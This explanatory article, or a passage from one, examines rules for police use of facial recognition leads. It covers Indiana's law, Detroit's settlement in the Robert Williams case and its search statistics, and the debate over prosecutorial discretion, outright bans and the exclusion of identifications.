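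Indiana also weakened the penalty before it passed the law. An earlier version of the bill warned that an identification might be suppressed as evidence if police broke the procedure, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services (2025). The final text, in Counsel Stack's *Indiana Statutes* (2026), instead allows a defendant to use the breach to support a claim that the witness was mistaken. Police may also follow an alternative procedure approved by the state's training board when the usual one is impracticable.

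### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit's police also had a lead-only rule. The city's police board approved it in 2019 and required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to sign it off, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news organisation. Police still arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 after a match and a line-up.

The settlement with Robert Williams in June 2024 was meant to stop that sequence. Its terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Before any photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that independent, reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. Even if the witness then picks the suspect, police need further independent evidence and the written approval of two commanders before they can arrest him or request a warrant.

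The line-up has new rules. The witness must have seen the offender in person, unlike the shop employee who picked Williams after watching a video. An officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect must present the photographs one at a time. None of the photographs may come from the search. A different photograph of a man found by the search will usually still look like the offender, so the requirement for other evidence is the more important protection.

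The directive also requires the examiner who finds a lead to "corroborate" it with a second examiner and a supervisor. All three look at the same pictures, so this is review rather than corroboration. The Michigan State Police examiner who chose Williams was also trained. In a 2023 deposition reported by The Washington Post, she said the pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips had struck her. Those similarities were presumably real, and a second examiner would have seen them too.

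The report that accompanies each lead may do more good. It must include:

- the original still, any changes made to it and any features that make it unreliable, such as poor light
- the number of candidates that the search returned
- how many other photographs of the same person were in the gallery, and when each was taken
- a warning that every result is wrong if the offender's photograph is not in the gallery

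The third item is easy to overlook. If the gallery holds six photographs of a man and the search returns only one, the other five count against the match, unless they are old or the still is very poor. Police must attach the report to any warrant request that names the person, so the judge receives details beyond a name and a percentage.

A careless commander could still approve a weak case, because the form's list of further evidence includes "witness statements" as well as DNA, fingerprints and phone records. The same box covers corroboration, such as a statement from a neighbour who saw the suspect's car outside the victim's house, and a statement from someone who only looked at the still and agreed that it resembles him, which is not corroboration.

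Detectives must also learn how a search works, how poor image quality affects it and what the new rules require. This is a better use of their time than learning to compare faces, since the examiners do the comparing. However, the settlement lists these subjects without requiring a test.

### Detroit before and after

Detroit has the best before-and-after figures of any place with such a rule. In 2020, officers submitted 115 search requests, 60 percent of which produced a possible match. The department ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. It told BridgeDetroit that the 2025 figure was 91 percent lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023, and attributed the decline to its policy changes. The department introduced those changes in August 2024, and it is impossible to tell without monthly figures how much of that year's decline came before them. Publicity about the lawsuits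 may also have discouraged officers from requesting searches.

Leads fell even more steeply than searches, from about 69 in 2020 to one in 2025, as the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) confirms. If 60 percent of searches still produced a lead, the chance of getting at most one lead from 2025's nine searches would be less than 1 in 200. The change may have come from requiring three people to agree, or the department may now run searches only in its hardest cases.

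With fewer leads, police are less likely to arrest a lookalike, but they also miss some correct identifications. If a third of the 2020 leads were correct, Detroit has lost about 23 correct identifications a year, though detectives may have solved some of those cases by other means.

These figures don't show whether wrongful arrests have fallen, because the department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many searches led to an arrest or a conviction. Its weekly report lists no policy violations in 2025, but that count covers searches, so it would not include an officer who ran a proper search and then held a line-up without other evidence. Detroit had three known wrongful arrests between 2019 and early 2023, so even two years without another could be due to chance.

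The settlement required the department to collect the missing baseline figure. Its civil rights division had to review every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a lead, and record whether independent evidence supported it. Where the division found none, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete but did not immediately provide its findings. If it published them with the same count for later years, readers could tell whether officers now corroborate more of their leads.

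### Discretion, exclusion and bans

Some prosecutors object to strict rules about what police must do with a facial recognition match. The Washington Post reported that police in Florence, Kentucky, where Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested, had arrested four people after face searches without independent corroboration. One pleaded guilty, and the other cases were pending in January 2025. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the practice, saying officers must be able to use "common sense and available methods".

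According to Government Technology, Scott Shellenberger, the chief prosecutor in Baltimore County, Maryland, supports his state's law but calls a face search the modern equivalent of a book of mugshots, which police used for decades without such laws. The comparison is fair in that a victim leafing through a book also chooses by resemblance. But a book holds far fewer faces than a national gallery, so its closest match will usually resemble the culprit less. Shellenberger told The Washington Post that Sawyer should never have been arrested.

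The case for discretion is stronger when delay is dangerous. A detective who thinks he has found a violent man may not want to call the man's employer, who could warn the suspect. The detective could still request phone records or check number-plate cameras for the suspect's car without alerting anyone. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators combined face searches with phone location data and social media posts, and more than 1,200 convictions followed. A small police department has fewer resources, but it would not need an investigation on that scale to meet a rule requiring one piece of independent evidence.

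Many critics want to go further than Detroit did. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer who worked on the Williams case, welcomed the fall in searches but told BridgeDetroit that the number should be zero. Only a complete ban avoids relying on officers to follow rules correctly after a search. But a ban also gives up every correct lead. The Michigan State Police argue that examiners would have to compare images by hand, at greater cost and risk to the public. A ban in one city would have limited effect, because other departments in Michigan can ask the state police to run searches for them.

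Courts could instead refuse to admit an identification that police obtained in breach of the rules. In February 2024, a judge in Gatlin's case watched the video of the line-up and immediately excluded the victim's identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Exclusion gives police a reason to follow the procedure, since they may lose the case if they don't, but it can also prevent the conviction of a guilty man whom the witness correctly recognised.

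The ruling in Gatlin's case came two and a half years after his arrest. His lawyer also needed to know that a face search had taken place, which she learned from the police report. When The Washington Post published its investigation, only seven states had laws that explicitly required such disclosure. The Detroit settlement requires police to give the search records to the prosecutor once they charge someone. The copy attached to the warrant request can help earlier, because a judge who sees a blurred still and no other evidence can refuse to sign the warrant.
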